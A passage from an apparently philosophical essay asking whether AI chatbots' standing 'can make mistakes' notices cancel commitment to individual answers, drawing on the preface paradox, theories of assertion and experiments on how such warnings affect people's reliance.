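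If commitments do not add up, the clerk has to defend each train time when asked about it, but does not have to defend the claim that all of them are right. If a passenger asked, "Are you saying that you'll get every train right today?", the clerk could answer "No" without taking back the 10.15. The clerk therefore remains committed to the 10.15 whether or not commitments add up.

Suppose the passenger asks instead, "How do you know it leaves at 10.15?" On Brandom's account, the clerk can infer the time from other claims they are entitled to make, say that they have seen it on the board, refer the passenger to another source, or show that the challenge has no basis. Otherwise the clerk should withdraw the claim. Pointing to a sign about possible mistakes does none of these. If anything, it supports the passenger's challenge, since the departure time could be one of those mistakes.

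The last argument is about what the answers are for. Brandom allows for "bare assertions", claims that the speaker refuses to defend, but as Shapiro explains, he thinks these must be exceptions. Hearers can rely on an assertion because they can refer any challenge back to the speaker, which they could not do if speakers generally refused to defend their claims. If the sign cancelled the commitment behind every answer, passengers would learn only what the clerk had said, and would have to look at the departure board anyway. The Munich court used a version of this argument against Google.

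This loss-of-use argument has limits. Brandom's point is about assertion as a whole, which could continue even if nobody at one ticket desk vouched for anything. Statements can also be useful when nobody stands behind them. If a stranger guesses that the York train usually goes from platform 3, the passenger knows where to look first. But a railway that invites passengers to rely on the clerk's answers can't consistently say that the clerk isn't committed to those answers.

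### One wrong dose in three versions

A medicine dose makes a good test because a mistake can do harm. Suppose a parent phones a pharmacy's advice line to ask how much cough syrup to give a child. The right dose is 5 millilitres, but the pharmacist reads the wrong line of a chart and says, "Give her 10 millilitres." The parent says this sounds like a lot and asks how the pharmacist knows. After the call, the parent gives the child 10 millilitres. The child is sick, and the parent pays for a taxi to the hospital. That evening the parent sees the right dose on the leaflet in the box and phones again.

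In the first version there is no notice. When the parent questions the dose, the pharmacist should give a reason, such as "It's on the chart for her age", or withdraw the answer. Looking at the chart again would have revealed the mistake. When the parent phones back, the pharmacist should withdraw the answer of 10 millilitres, confirm that the dose is 5, apologise, and advise the parent on what to do next. The pharmacy may also owe the taxi fare, because people depend on pharmacists to get doses right.

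In the second version, every call begins with a recording that says, "Our advisers can make mistakes. Please check important information." The conversation then starts as before, but when the parent asks how the pharmacist knows, the pharmacist replies, "Well, the recording did say that we can make mistakes." The parent has no more reason than before to believe that 10 millilitres is right, and the pharmacist hasn't withdrawn the claim, so the pharmacist still needs to answer the question.

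The recording doesn't remove the duty to retract either. When the parent phones back, the pharmacist can't say there is nothing to withdraw because the recording warned of possible mistakes. The parent may have told a grandparent to give the same dose the next day, and needs a clear statement that the dose was wrong.

Repair is less straightforward, because the pharmacy had used its recording to ask the parent to check important information, and the leaflet was in the box. Perhaps the parent should therefore bear some of the cost. But the parent did check in one way, by asking the pharmacist how they knew. If the pharmacist dismissed that question, the recording is a poor reason for the pharmacy to pay less.

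In the third version there is no recording, but the pharmacist says, "I think it's 10 millilitres, but I'm not certain." If the parent asks whether that is right, the pharmacist can say, "I don't know. Look at the leaflet." After an unhedged answer, that reply would have been backing down. The pharmacist should still be able to explain why they thought it was 10. When the parent phones back, the pharmacist should still correct the figure, but has less to withdraw because they never presented the dose as settled.

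The hedge also puts more of the risk on a parent who gives the 10 millilitres anyway, since the pharmacist has expressed doubt about that dose. But the pharmacist may still be partly to blame, because someone with a chart to hand should perhaps not be guessing at a child's dose at all.

| Duty | No notice | Standing notice | Hedge on the dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| To justify | Give a reason for 10 ml or withdraw it | The same | Explain the guess, but may admit to not knowing |
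| To retract | Withdraw 10 ml and give the right dose | The same | Correct the guess |
| To repair | Apologise, help and perhaps pay | Apologise and help, but perhaps pay less if the parent skipped an easy check | Usually less, unless guessing was itself careless |

The argument from fair warning therefore has some force when we ask who should bear the loss, but none when the parent asks whether the dose is right or when the pharmacist learns that it is wrong. If the recording worked like a hedge on every sentence, the second version should have turned out like the third, but only the hedge allowed the pharmacist to say "I don't know" without backing down.

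### Keeping the commitment but changing the reliance

A middle position is that the speaker remains fully committed to each answer, but the notice may reduce the blame for a mistake or limit how far the hearer may rely on the answer without checking it. This position falls between the view that the notice cancels the commitment and the view that it changes nothing.

An excuse can reduce a speaker's blame without reducing their commitment. Marsili imagines Bodo, a man in the Middle Ages who asserts that the Sun revolves around the Earth. Bodo has good evidence by the standards of his time, so we should excuse him for being wrong. But an excuse makes sense only if he was responsible for the claim.

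A standing notice is not much of an excuse in this sense. Bodo's excuse concerns his evidence for his claim. A pharmacist who correctly read a misprinted chart would have a similar excuse, with or without a recording. The recording has nothing to do with why the pharmacist in our example looked at the wrong line, so it can't make that slip less careless. If it reduces the pharmacist's share of the blame, that is because the parent also had a chance to prevent the harm.

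The notice has more effect on how far the hearer may rely on an answer. Goldberg similarly argues that when everyone knows an internet statement is anonymous, speakers and hearers are entitled to expect less of one another. Marsili replies that anonymous speakers are still committed to what they say, since we could rightly blame them for a false claim if we found out who they were. But anonymous speakers know they are unlikely to be penalized, so their readers have less reason to trust them.

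If this is right, a plain notice about mistakes undermines trust less than a limit on liability does. The pharmacist who works under the recording still has a reputation to lose, and so a reason to be careful. The liability cap in OpenAI's terms reduces what a wrong answer could cost the company. The company's reputation is still at stake, but a user who knows about the cap has one less reason to trust the answers.

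Shapiro considers a speaker who says, "I wouldn't put any stock in this claim if I were you", and then makes the claim. He thinks that the speaker may still be committed to it, but that the hearer may no longer be able to rely on the speaker's word. Suppose the pharmacist had said this about the 10 millilitres, and the parent then told the grandparent the dose. If the grandparent asked how the parent knew, "The pharmacist told me" would no longer be an adequate answer. The pharmacist would still have to retract what they said on learning that the dose was wrong.

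A standing notice is a much milder warning, so it should have a milder effect. It might mean that the parent can rely on the pharmacist's word about when the pharmacy closes, but should check a dose before acting on it or passing it on. Skovgaard-Olsen similarly advises readers of books to take the author's fallibility seriously and decide for themselves, claim by claim, what they are entitled to accept.

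How much the notice changes also depends on whether the hearer can check what they are told. A parent who has the leaflet has little excuse for not reading it. A parent who phoned at three in the morning because the leaflet was missing hears the same recorded warning but has no good way to act on it, and the pharmacy can hardly use the recording as a reason to do less for them.

The middle position fails if hearers have to check everything, because they could then never rely on an answer without checking it, and the loss-of-use argument would apply again. The wording of a notice therefore matters. The request to check in ChatGPT's notice covers only "important info", so users can rely on less important answers without checking them. Gemini's footnote makes no such exception.

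## Who is committed when a chatbot gives the answer and a company gives the notice?

If a company speaks through its chatbot, the company is committed to both the answers and the notice, so the preface analogy largely holds. But philosophers disagree about whether companies speak this way. Some think the chatbot itself asserts the answers, or does something close to asserting them, and others think nobody asserts them.

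Makinson's paradox arises only when one person holds all the conflicting beliefs. If a critic had written the preface, the author and the critic would disagree, but neither would have to hold inconsistent beliefs. When the traveller asks about trains to York, a model generates "The next train leaves at 10.15", but the people who wrote "can make mistakes" never saw that sentence. A traveller who believes 500 varied answers faces the paradox no matter who produced them, but whether a speaker faces it depends on who the speaker is.

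### Can a chatbot make an assertion?

*Chatting with Bots* (Williams and Bayne, 2024) gives three reasons to take chatbot assertion seriously. First, people who worry that chatbots "hallucinate" already distinguish assertion from fiction. They mind when a chatbot presents a false train time as fact, but not when it invents a train for a short story they asked for. Second, informing people seems to be part of what chatbots are for, since people use them because the answers are true often enough. Third, chatbots can respond when an answer is challenged. A traveller who types "Are you sure?" may get a reason or a correction, which a station clock can't provide.

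Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, set two requirements for a speaker to be able to assert. It must produce outputs with a descriptive function, meaning roughly that they are supposed to be true or informative, and the people it deals with must be able to sanction it.

A language model that has had only the first stage of training fails the first requirement, because its function is at most to continue a text in a likely way. Developers usually train models further before releasing them as chatbots. Butlin and Viebahn think models trained for "correctness", or for "groundedness" (roughly, having support from reliable sources), may meet the first requirement, but they argue that even these models fail the second.

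Williams and Bayne explain that a speaker can be sanctioned, in this sense, only if people keep track of the speaker's credibility, the speaker is sensitive to this, and losing credibility is bad for the speaker. Users can keep track of how reliable a chatbot is, and some chatbots may be sensitive to this because developers train them on people's ratings of their answers. But Butlin and Viebahn hold that nothing is good or bad for a chatbot, because it has no interests. To have interests, it would probably have to be conscious or care about something in itself or its surroundings.

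They illustrate this with a thermometer that has a button for reporting wrong readings. After enough reports, it cleans and recalibrates itself. People track its accuracy and it responds to them, but it still doesn't seem to assert that the room is at 20 degrees.

Butlin and Viebahn discussed LaMDA and Sparrow, two early chatbots from Google and DeepMind, but a much more capable chatbot would still fail their test if it had nothing to lose. Progress in AI could more easily undermine some other arguments. *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts* (2026) argues that language models cannot learn causal relations, so they cannot understand other minds, and so they cannot perform speech acts. Newer models could prove the first claim wrong.

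Leighton (2025) finds that language models are highly sensitive to conversational norms but have no responsibility under them. This could explain how a chatbot can politely withdraw a wrong train time without having been answerable for it. Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, stresses that cooperative speakers care about getting things right for the people they talk to.

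Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever think that such requirements may reflect a bias towards human speakers. In *Making AI Intelligible* (2024), they suggest removing the features peculiar to humans from theories of assertion until the theories fit machines. On one theory they discuss, to assert something is to commit to withdrawing it if it is shown to be false. Chatbots often withdraw claims when users correct them, but withdrawing a claim is not the same as having been committed to withdrawing it. Williams and Bayne doubt that the project will succeed. Someone would have to develop the new theory and show that it is better than existing theories, and Cappelen and Dever have done neither.

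### Something less than an assertion

Williams and Bayne propose that chatbots make "proto-assertions". They compare chatbots with toddlers. When a parent asks what a toddler did today and the toddler says "zoo!", the answer resembles an assertion, but the toddler may only partly understand the word and has little grasp of what the parent knows. Williams and Bayne think children learn to assert gradually, much as they learn to walk.

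Chatbots also seem to have some of the relevant abilities, at least partly. Williams and Bayne cite a 2024 study of two models from the LLaMA family, which found patterns of internal activity that tracked whether a statement was true. Shifting these patterns made the models treat false statements as true, or true ones as false. This suggests that the models had something a little like beliefs. The self-cleaning thermometer has nothing like beliefs and can't explain or defend its readings, so Williams and Bayne can deny that it makes even proto-assertions.

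The philosophers Mitchell Green and Jan Michel reject partial speech acts, seeing no clear sense in which somebody could promise or assert something to some degree. Marsili's *Rethinking Assertion in the Age of AI* takes a more pluralist view, on which chatbots satisfy different conceptions of assertion to different degrees. That would explain why people feel that chatbots assert things in one sense but not in another.

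A chatbot can fulfil some parts of assertoric commitment but not others. It can often give a reason for saying that the traveller's train leaves at 10.15, and it can correct the time when someone points out a mistake. But it can't take responsibility for the traveller's reliance on its answer in a way that has consequences for it. If it apologises for the missed train, the traveller still has to buy another ticket.

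If chatbots make proto-assertions, the notice is like a parent's remark to a visitor that their toddler gets things wrong. Neither the parent nor the toddler is admitting a mistake of their own. The visitor learns to be careful about believing "zoo!", but the remark doesn't change what the toddler said. The preface analogy fails because the chatbot gives the answer and the company gives the notice. It would fail for the same reason if chatbots could make full assertions.

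If Butlin and Viebahn are right that the chatbot asserts nothing, and nobody else asserts anything through it, then nobody is committed to the answer and the notice has no commitment to weaken. The notice is a warning about a product, like a label on a thermometer stating that readings may be off by two degrees, though the label is more informative because it gives the size of the possible error.

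### When the company speaks through the chatbot

Companies have something to lose when a chatbot is wrong, since users can leave and newspapers can report the errors. This makes the company a natural candidate for the speaker. The philosopher Philip Nickel suggested in 2013 that the ultimate responsibility for a machine's speech lies with people or companies, or with nobody. His model was a father who sends his eight-year-old daughter to buy a bag of flour. She speaks to the shopkeeper, but the request is her father's. In the same way, a chatbot's answer could be a proxy assertion, which a company makes through the chatbot.

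The notice would then be a speaker's admission about its own answers, as in a preface. Makinson's author believes each claim in the book, whereas nobody at the company has read the answer about the 10.15 or formed a belief about it. So the company need not have inconsistent beliefs. Like the author, though, it is committed to each answer while admitting that some may be wrong.

Williams and Bayne raise two objections to the proxy view. The first is that an ordinary conversation with a general-purpose chatbot has no clear "principal", the person or company that would be making the assertion. We can trace the request for flour back to the father, but software generates a chatbot's answer without direct human involvement. Green and Michel describe a police department that issues traffic fines through an AI system and implicitly endorses whatever the system produces. Williams and Bayne accept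 that the department may be a principal, but point out that few uses of chatbots are like this.

The second objection comes from Butlin and Viebahn, who distinguish two kinds of proxy. If a proxy reads out a script, the principal makes the assertion and the proxy is only a channel. If the proxy can choose what to say, as a spokesperson often can, the proxy makes assertions too, about what the principal believes. Treating a chatbot as a spokesperson brings back the question of whether it can assert anything, while treating it as a channel classes it with talking clocks, which Williams and Bayne think ignores how much more a chatbot can do.

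The example of a departure board suggests that neither objection settles who is committed. Software can calculate the times and display them without anyone at the railway reading them first. Yet a passenger who misses a train because of the board can rightly complain that the railway gave the wrong time, because the railway committed itself in advance to whatever the board would show. Much more sophisticated software wouldn't release the railway from that commitment, even if it counted as more than a channel.

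Whether the company has taken on that role therefore matters, and it depends on who runs the chatbot. A railway that puts a chatbot on its website to answer questions about its own trains seems to have done so. Similarly, the law firm DLA Piper (2026) reports that a German court held two doctors responsible for what their company's chatbot said about their qualifications. The case for treating a chatbot's maker as the speaker is weaker when the traveller asks a general-purpose chatbot about somebody else's trains, even though the model may be the same. *Caveat Lector* (2024), a paper on language models in legal practice, notes that people may trust one firm's chatbot more than Microsoft's even if both use the same model.

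The wording of a notice can also affect whether the company has taken on the role of speaker. A board with the sign "This board can make mistakes" is still the railway's board. With a sign reading "Do not attribute these times to the railway", the railway would be trying not to be the speaker at all. Google's statement that Gemini's responses "should not be attributed to Google" is like the second sign. The footnote under Gemini's answers is like the first, so on its own it gives the traveller no reason to think that Google isn't speaking.

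A company could also claim that when its chatbot gives 10.15 as a train's departure time, the company is asserting only that its system produced this answer. The notice would then limit what the company says, and the company would almost never say anything false. But a traveller can already see the answer and wants to know when the train leaves.

Monti (2026), in *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models*, calls chatbots "linguistic machines" and argues that any claims to truth in their output derive from claims in the texts used to train them. This suggests that the speaker may be whoever made the original claim. If a chatbot has copied the 10.15 from an official timetable, the railway has asserted that the train leaves then. The notice would be a warning that the chatbot may have copied it wrongly. If it has, and the timetable gives 10.25, the railway never asserted that the train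 leaves at 10.15, and the traveller still doesn't know who did.

### Pretending that someone has spoken

Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, argues that nobody asserts the 10.15 and that a chatbot's words literally have no meaning. On many theories, words mean something because a speaker intends to communicate, follows linguistic conventions, or has the right causal connection to the things the words refer to. Mallory thinks current chatbots meet none of these conditions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, reach the same conclusion because they think language models can't have the right kinds of intentions.

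This seems to leave unexplained how anyone can learn a train time from a chatbot. Mallory proposes that we engage in make-believe. He draws on the philosopher of art Kendall Walton, who pointed out that pretending can teach us about the real world. If someone tells you that the town of Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot, you imagine Italy as a boot and learn where the town is. Similarly, the traveller pretends that somebody has told them about the 10.15, and may learn something true about the train.

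Users who do this need not be confused. Mallory discusses ELIZA, a simple program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote to parody a psychotherapist. Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work on it for months, but after a few exchanges with it, she asked him to leave the room. Weizenbaum took such reactions as evidence of "powerful delusional thinking". Mallory thinks the secretary could have been imagining a conversation while knowing that ELIZA was a program.

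On this view, the notice is the only statement on the screen that someone really makes. It reads more like a warning on a map that some roads may have changed than a cue not to take the answers as assertions. "Can make mistakes" would be a strange way to give that cue, since people who really do make assertions also make mistakes. Someone who finds Crotone by picturing Italy as a boot needs to know how accurate the comparison is, and the traveller likewise needs to know how often the pretended speaker is right.

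The speaker's version of the preface paradox disappears, because the company asserts the notice and nobody asserts the answers. The user's version remains, because when the traveller stops pretending and plans a journey around the 10.15, they have a real belief about the train, which they can combine with the belief that some of the chatbot's answers are wrong.

Williams and Bayne object that Mallory treats chatbots and calculators alike as props, differing only in how well they support the pretence. They think a chatbot is closer to a human speaker in substance as well as in appearance. Mallory limits his account to chatbots that existed when he wrote, and accepts that later systems might have intentions or follow conventions. A fictionalist today would therefore have to show that newer systems still have no intentions and follow no conventions.

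### Why users still blame the chatbot

Löhr (2025), in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, starts from how people talk with digital assistants. When an assistant wrongly says that a film starts at eight, the user complains to it, and it apologises. Löhr argues that we can't make sense of this without words like "said", "promised" and "apologised", and that these words imply commitments. A speaker who asserts something owes the hearer the truth and a good reason for the claim. The commitment is to that hearer in particular, whereas a careless driver is accountable to everyone.

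The chatbot doesn't seem able to have such a commitment. Löhr argues that often nobody else has it either, which he calls a "speech act responsibility gap". He accepts the proxy view for simple transactions. If you order chocolate through Amazon's assistant Alexa and receive socks, Amazon owes you an apology. But if Alexa wrongly tells you that the sun is shining, he thinks it would be inappropriate to hold Amazon responsible.

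His main example, an imaginary "Alexa 2.0", comes with something like a standing notice. Its manual includes the warning "Don't expect it to get everything right immediately!", because the assistant has to learn from its owner. One evening, the assistant doesn't turn the oven on at six, and the owner comes home to a cold dinner. Amazon's technicians find no fault and repeat that the assistant occasionally makes errors. Löhr concludes that Amazon isn't responsible for the cold dinner, but would be responsible for a defective product if the mistakes continued for months.

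On this account, Amazon's warning is about a product. It helps excuse Amazon from answering for the assistant's particular mistakes, but it doesn't make anyone else answerable for them. The preface analogy fails because an author who admits to errors must still answer for them, whereas Amazon is warning about claims that Löhr thinks the company never made.

Löhr sees two solutions. We could deny that chatbots speak at all, but then we would have no words for what they do. He prefers to broaden our idea of responsibility so that it can apply to the chatbot itself. It is unclear how much this would help the traveller. They could correctly say that the chatbot was responsible for the missed train, but they would have nobody to ask for a refund of the fare.

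The argument also works best for a device that keeps changing in its owner's home, where the manufacturer can't predict or control what it will say. The company behind a general-purpose chatbot can't predict each answer either, but it decides how to train the model and whether the model should look up train times before giving them. Employers often can't predict what their staff will tell customers, and that alone doesn't excuse them.

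Our habits of speech don't show who is committed either. Drivers say that the satnav told them to turn left, but few think it owes them an explanation. Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, quotes the philosopher Sanford Goldberg, who wrote that when a computer gives false information, we blame the programmer or our own use of it, "but not the computer itself". Löhr is more convincing about what users want in the middle of a conversation. If the chatbot said the film started at eight and it didn't, they want the chatbot to correct the mistake straight away.

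Legal scholars have discussed ChatGPT's notice more directly, and they also treat it as a company's warning. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (2023) concludes that such a disclaimer probably would not protect the company in a defamation case, except in very specific circumstances. If the notice did protect the company, it might make the user more liable for repeating the falsehood, since the user would have known that the answer could be wrong.

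That last point also applies outside the law. If the traveller tells a friend, "The train leaves at 10.15", the traveller has made an assertion, even if nobody had made one before. The friend can ask how the traveller knows. The friend hasn't seen the notice, so the warning is lost if the traveller doesn't mention the chatbot.

### When the chatbot writes "I may be wrong"

A chatbot can also produce an admission itself, as when it answers ten questions and then adds, "I can make mistakes." If chatbots are speakers, this is closer to Makinson's preface than the footer is, because the same speaker has given the answers and made the admission. If the company speaks through the chatbot, the company has made the admission twice, in the footer and through the chatbot. For Mallory, the chatbot's admission would be part of the make-believe, like a novel's narrator confessing to a poor memory.

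"I may be wrong about this train" is different again, because it hedges one answer, so whoever is committed to that answer is committed to less. In an example from *The Polite Liar* (2025), a model with no access to a user's calendar states, "The meeting is at 3 PM." The paper treats this as an assertion that claims knowledge the model doesn't have. That assumes models can make assertions, but even if they can't, "I can't see your calendar" would give the user a specific reason to doubt the time, which the footer doesn't.

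The chatbot's own warnings don't always depend on how doubtful the answer is. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) examined 35,055 open-ended responses from 41 models to questions about mental health care. About 11 per cent included a disclaimer that the model was not qualified to give medical recommendations. The rate was 14 per cent when the question appeared to come from a patient or caregiver and 6 per cent when it appeared to come from a clinician. Twenty-one models gave the disclaimer in fewer than 2 per cent of their responses.

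These disclaimers are more selective than a footer, and they were most common, at 21 per cent, in answers about medication. But they also seem to have varied partly with who was asking. That may be sensible, since a clinician can more easily spot a bad recommendation, but it means a patient shouldn't assume that an answer without a disclaimer is safer than one with a disclaimer.

A chatbot may also be unable to admit anything sincerely. Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz argue in *Bullshit chatbot apologies* that chatbots produce the words of an apology because people say such things, but are not the kind of agent that can take responsibility. The same could be true of "I may be wrong about this". But a warning can be useful without being sincere, as a car's fuel light is, whereas an apology loses most of its point if nobody is sorry.

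A hedge still doesn't show the traveller why the chatbot gave 10.15. *No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act* (Jülich, 2026) argues that when a machine gives a flat answer to a high-stakes question, such as whether a cabinet secretary is corrupt, people must be able to identify and challenge the grounds for it. A train time matters less, but its grounds are easier to supply. If the answer links to the railway's timetable and the timetable is wrong, the traveller can complain to the railway.

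## Do people treat single answers differently when a notice is shown?

A general notice makes people slightly less likely to accept a wrong answer in some experiments, but not in all. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) reviewed research on how people use AI advice and concluded that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures they considered.

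Their review separates three easily confused reactions. Skepticism means recognising that an answer may need checking, verification means checking it, and reliance means letting it affect a decision. A traveller can suspect that an AI has given the wrong departure time and still act on it without checking. Nearly all the experiments in the review measured reliance, and few measured the other two directly.

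Lower reliance isn't always an improvement. Suppose a chatbot gives the traveller ten train times, eight of them right, and the traveller would normally act on all ten. A notice that led the traveller to reject only the two wrong times would help. If it led them to reject five times at random, they would on average lose four right times and avoid one wrong one. Overreliance would fall in both cases, so we also need to know how the notice affects reliance on right answers.

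### A disclaimer on logic questions and jars of beans

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, measured both. They recruited 400 people in the United States to answer two logic questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools, and to estimate how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two photographed jars. Participants answered each question alone, then saw advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o and could change their answer. The LSAT advice was equally likely to be right or wrong, and correct answers earned a small bonus.

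One group saw the advice by itself. A second saw advice that always ended with a disclaimer, which began "Remember to verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem" and added that the chatbot might not know the full context. A third saw highlighting on words the model had given a low probability. The last group saw an argument for an unstated answer, which they had to work out themselves.

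The table gives the LSAT results for cases where the advice differed from the participant's first answer. A ratio of 1 would mean people followed wrong advice as readily as right advice.

| Change to the advice | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 56% | 1.17 |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 1.62 |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 1.35 |
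| Answer only implied | 58% | 37% | 1.54 |

The disclaimer group followed wrong advice less often and right advice slightly more often, as we would expect if people were telling right advice from wrong. With the other two changes, people followed both kinds of advice less often.

But the evidence for sorting is fairly weak. The five-point rise for right advice could easily be chance (p = 0.2), and the twelve-point fall for wrong advice is borderline (p = 0.05). The improvement in the ratio is significant (p = 0.04), but it is the only significant improvement among twelve such comparisons across the two tasks. One result at that level would not be surprising even if there were no real effects.

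The disclaimer did not significantly improve final scores on the LSAT questions either, perhaps partly because of how Bo and colleagues counted overreliance. Only 36 per cent of first answers were right, and a participant who swapped one wrong answer for another counted as overrelying, although the swap did not change their score. Some of the wrong advice that the disclaimer group resisted would therefore not have lowered their scores.

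In the estimation task, advice counted as bad if it was further from the true number than the participant's own guess. Without a disclaimer, 47 per cent of people adopted good advice almost completely, and 32 per cent did so with bad advice. With the disclaimer, these figures were 39 and 21 per cent. The ratio of good to bad advice adopted was slightly higher with the disclaimer, both here and on two looser measures of reliance, but the difference was never significant. Overall, people moved less towards the advice when they saw the disclaimer.

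The results may have differed between the tasks because people can reread a logical argument and find the flaw, but can't count beans hidden behind other beans. Bo and colleagues asked participants not to look anything up, so those told to "verify" an answer could only think about it again. Someone with a timetable could respond to the same request by checking the answer against it.

The disclaimer also differed from the notices on most AI services. It was part of the answer, used the word "I", and mentioned missing context rather than mistakes. A notice in a footer might have less effect.

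### Spotting false answers

*Fakes of Varying Shades* (Nahar, Seo and colleagues, 2024) provides better evidence that a general warning can help people sort true answers from false ones. For each of 54 general-knowledge questions, the researchers had ChatGPT write a true answer, a version with a subtle falsehood, and a version with an obvious one. In one example, something white became "pale violet" in the subtle version and "a brilliant shade of neon green" in the obvious one.

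Each of the 419 participants rated the accuracy of 18 answers, six of each kind, on a scale from 1 to 5. About half saw a warning with every answer, modelled on ChatGPT's notice at the time: "The responses may contain inaccurate information about people, places, or facts."

| Kind of answer | Average rating without warning | Average rating with warning |
|---|---|---|
| True | 3.98 | 4.00 |
| Subtly false | 3.29 | 3.13 |
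| Obviously false | 2.56 | 2.30 |

The warning lowered the ratings of false answers and left those of true answers almost unchanged, but the effect was small. People who saw the warning recognised 32 per cent of the subtle falsehoods, compared with 25 per cent among those who did not see it. For the obvious falsehoods, the figures were 57 and 48 per cent.

The same sentence under every answer could still help readers tell right answers from wrong ones, because readers often know things that they don't think to use. Someone who has seen many photographs from space may accept a strange claim about a colour until a warning makes them stop and compare it with what they remember. If the warning worked this way, it should help less with a train time, because most travellers have no memory of the timetable.

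Nahar and colleagues also asked all participants to rate accuracy, which few people do while planning a journey. The warning did not make participants less willing to "like" or "share" false answers. They could do so before rating an answer's accuracy, so some may not have been thinking about whether it was true. A traveller who tells a friend about a 10.15 departure may be just as inattentive.

### ChatGPT's own words

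Two experiments used the wording "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." and neither found that it changed how much people relied on what they read.

*'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) reports an experiment in which 186 fourth-year medical students chose between two diagnoses for each of three imaginary patients. They then read feedback, attributed to ChatGPT, that always argued for the other diagnosis. Of those who saw no warning, 15.3 per cent changed their diagnosis, compared with 15.9 per cent of those who saw a prominent one.

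The title claims more than these figures support. The margin of error is wide enough that the warning could have roughly halved the odds of a change or more than doubled them. Students also relied so little on ChatGPT that a warning could not have reduced their reliance much, and Kıyak and colleagues suggest that its credibility was already too low to fall much further. They also made each patient's symptoms fit both diagnoses, so ChatGPT's advice was neither clearly right nor clearly wrong, and the experiment can't show whether the warning helped students tell good advice from bad.

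In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025) divided 603 American adults into six groups of about 100. Most read a one-sided article, written with ChatGPT, arguing that cutting taxes for companies and high earners benefits everyone. One group then saw ChatGPT's notice. Participants later rated their agreement with statements on the subject, and the article had influenced those who saw the notice about as much as those who didn't. Nobody read an accurate article on the subject, so this experiment can't test sorting either.

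Another group read a longer passage before the article, explaining that AI systems absorb human biases and sometimes invent facts. The passage lowered their trust in AI-generated information generally but did not significantly reduce the article's influence. A second experiment with 620 people had the same result.

This resembles the attitude of Makinson's author, but we can't tell whether participants reasoned the same way. Spearing and colleagues suggest that participants may simply have known too little economics to find the flaws. In the second experiment, a short correction stating that the article's evidence was largely incorrect reduced the article's influence, but not significantly more than the general passage did. Only people who read both showed no detectable influence from the article.

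Blanchard and colleagues cite both experiments in their case against general warnings. But their review doesn't include Nahar and colleagues' experiment, and their summary of Bo and colleagues' experiment leaves out the gain on the LSAT questions. It is still fair to call the evidence weak and mixed, but not useless.

### Signals attached to one answer

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, varied parts of the answer itself. Their 308 participants answered difficult factual questions with help from Theta, an imaginary chatbot. Some of its answers were right and some wrong, and each came with or without an explanation and with or without links to sources.

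When an answer included links to sources, people were more likely to rely on it if it was right and less likely if it was wrong. Explanations made people more likely to rely on an answer whether it was right or wrong. Chatbots usually explain their answers without being asked, so a notice may have to offset several sentences of fluent support for a wrong answer.

People relied less on Theta's wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself than when there was no explanation. A contradiction means that at least one of two specific claims is false, which gives people a strong reason to doubt both. But only three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions, and Kim and colleagues did not add them deliberately, so the answers may have differed in other ways.

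Warren and colleagues also tested the confidence labels they had designed, in an experiment with 5,151 American adults. They showed each person a screenshot of one chatbot answer about gardening, physics or medicine. Some answers were wrong, including one that recommended watering a snake plant every day. Many carried a sign of high or low confidence that was unrelated to whether the answer was right.

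People who saw a confidence label rated the accuracy of right answers 3.77 out of 5 on average and that of wrong answers 3.62. They also gave answers labeled high-confidence an average of 3.77 and those labeled low-confidence 3.62. The label therefore made about as much difference as whether the answer was right. Both differences are small, but they suggest that people would follow a misleading label as readily as a reliable one.

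The experiment shows that people respond to such labels, but not whether accurate labels would help them tell right answers from wrong ones. It also had no condition with a standing notice, so it doesn't show whether labels or a standing notice would work better.

A company could also make its general notice more specific. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment by Cabrera and others in which people learned where an AI system tended to fail. This helped them find errors and rely on the system more appropriately in three kinds of task. Similarly, the company might warn the traveller that the chatbot is often wrong about timetables that changed in the past week. The warning would still not be about the 10.15 in particular, but it would give the traveller a better idea of when to check.

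### Following advice that is wrong

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) gives some idea of what a notice has to counteract. The researchers asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They chose these questions because the AI model they used nearly always got them wrong. Participants could always decline to answer.

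In the first experiment, people without AI declined 36 per cent of the time, compared with 6 per cent for people who could consult it. In a later experiment, access to AI cut the share of correct answers from 28 to 10 per cent, while average confidence rose from about 30 to 76 out of 100.

Financial incentives helped only a little. In the final experiment, the AI's advice appeared automatically, as search summaries do. When people gained ten cents for a right answer and lost ten for a wrong one, those without AI declined to answer 39 per cent of the time and those with it 7 per cent. Marcoccia and colleagues compared AI advice with no advice, so their results show how easily an available answer can replace "I don't know", but not what a notice would have done. They also chose questions on which the AI was unusually unreliable.

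People can learn to distrust a bad adviser if they find out when it was wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed science, logic and probability questions with an AI assistant. The assistant always argued for the right answer with some participants and always for the wrong answer with others. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to trust the helpful assistant 67 per cent of the time and the unhelpful one 21 per cent. Without that feedback, the unhelpful assistant persuaded them 48 per cent of the time and the helpful one 38 per cent.

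The traveller who was told of a 10.15 train finds out at the platform whether the answer was right. If the train doesn't exist, they will probably be more careful next time, with or without a notice. Someone who asks about the causes of a war or the best treatment for back pain may never find out that the answer was wrong. For them a notice may be the only reminder that errors happen, but it can't replace knowing which answers were wrong.

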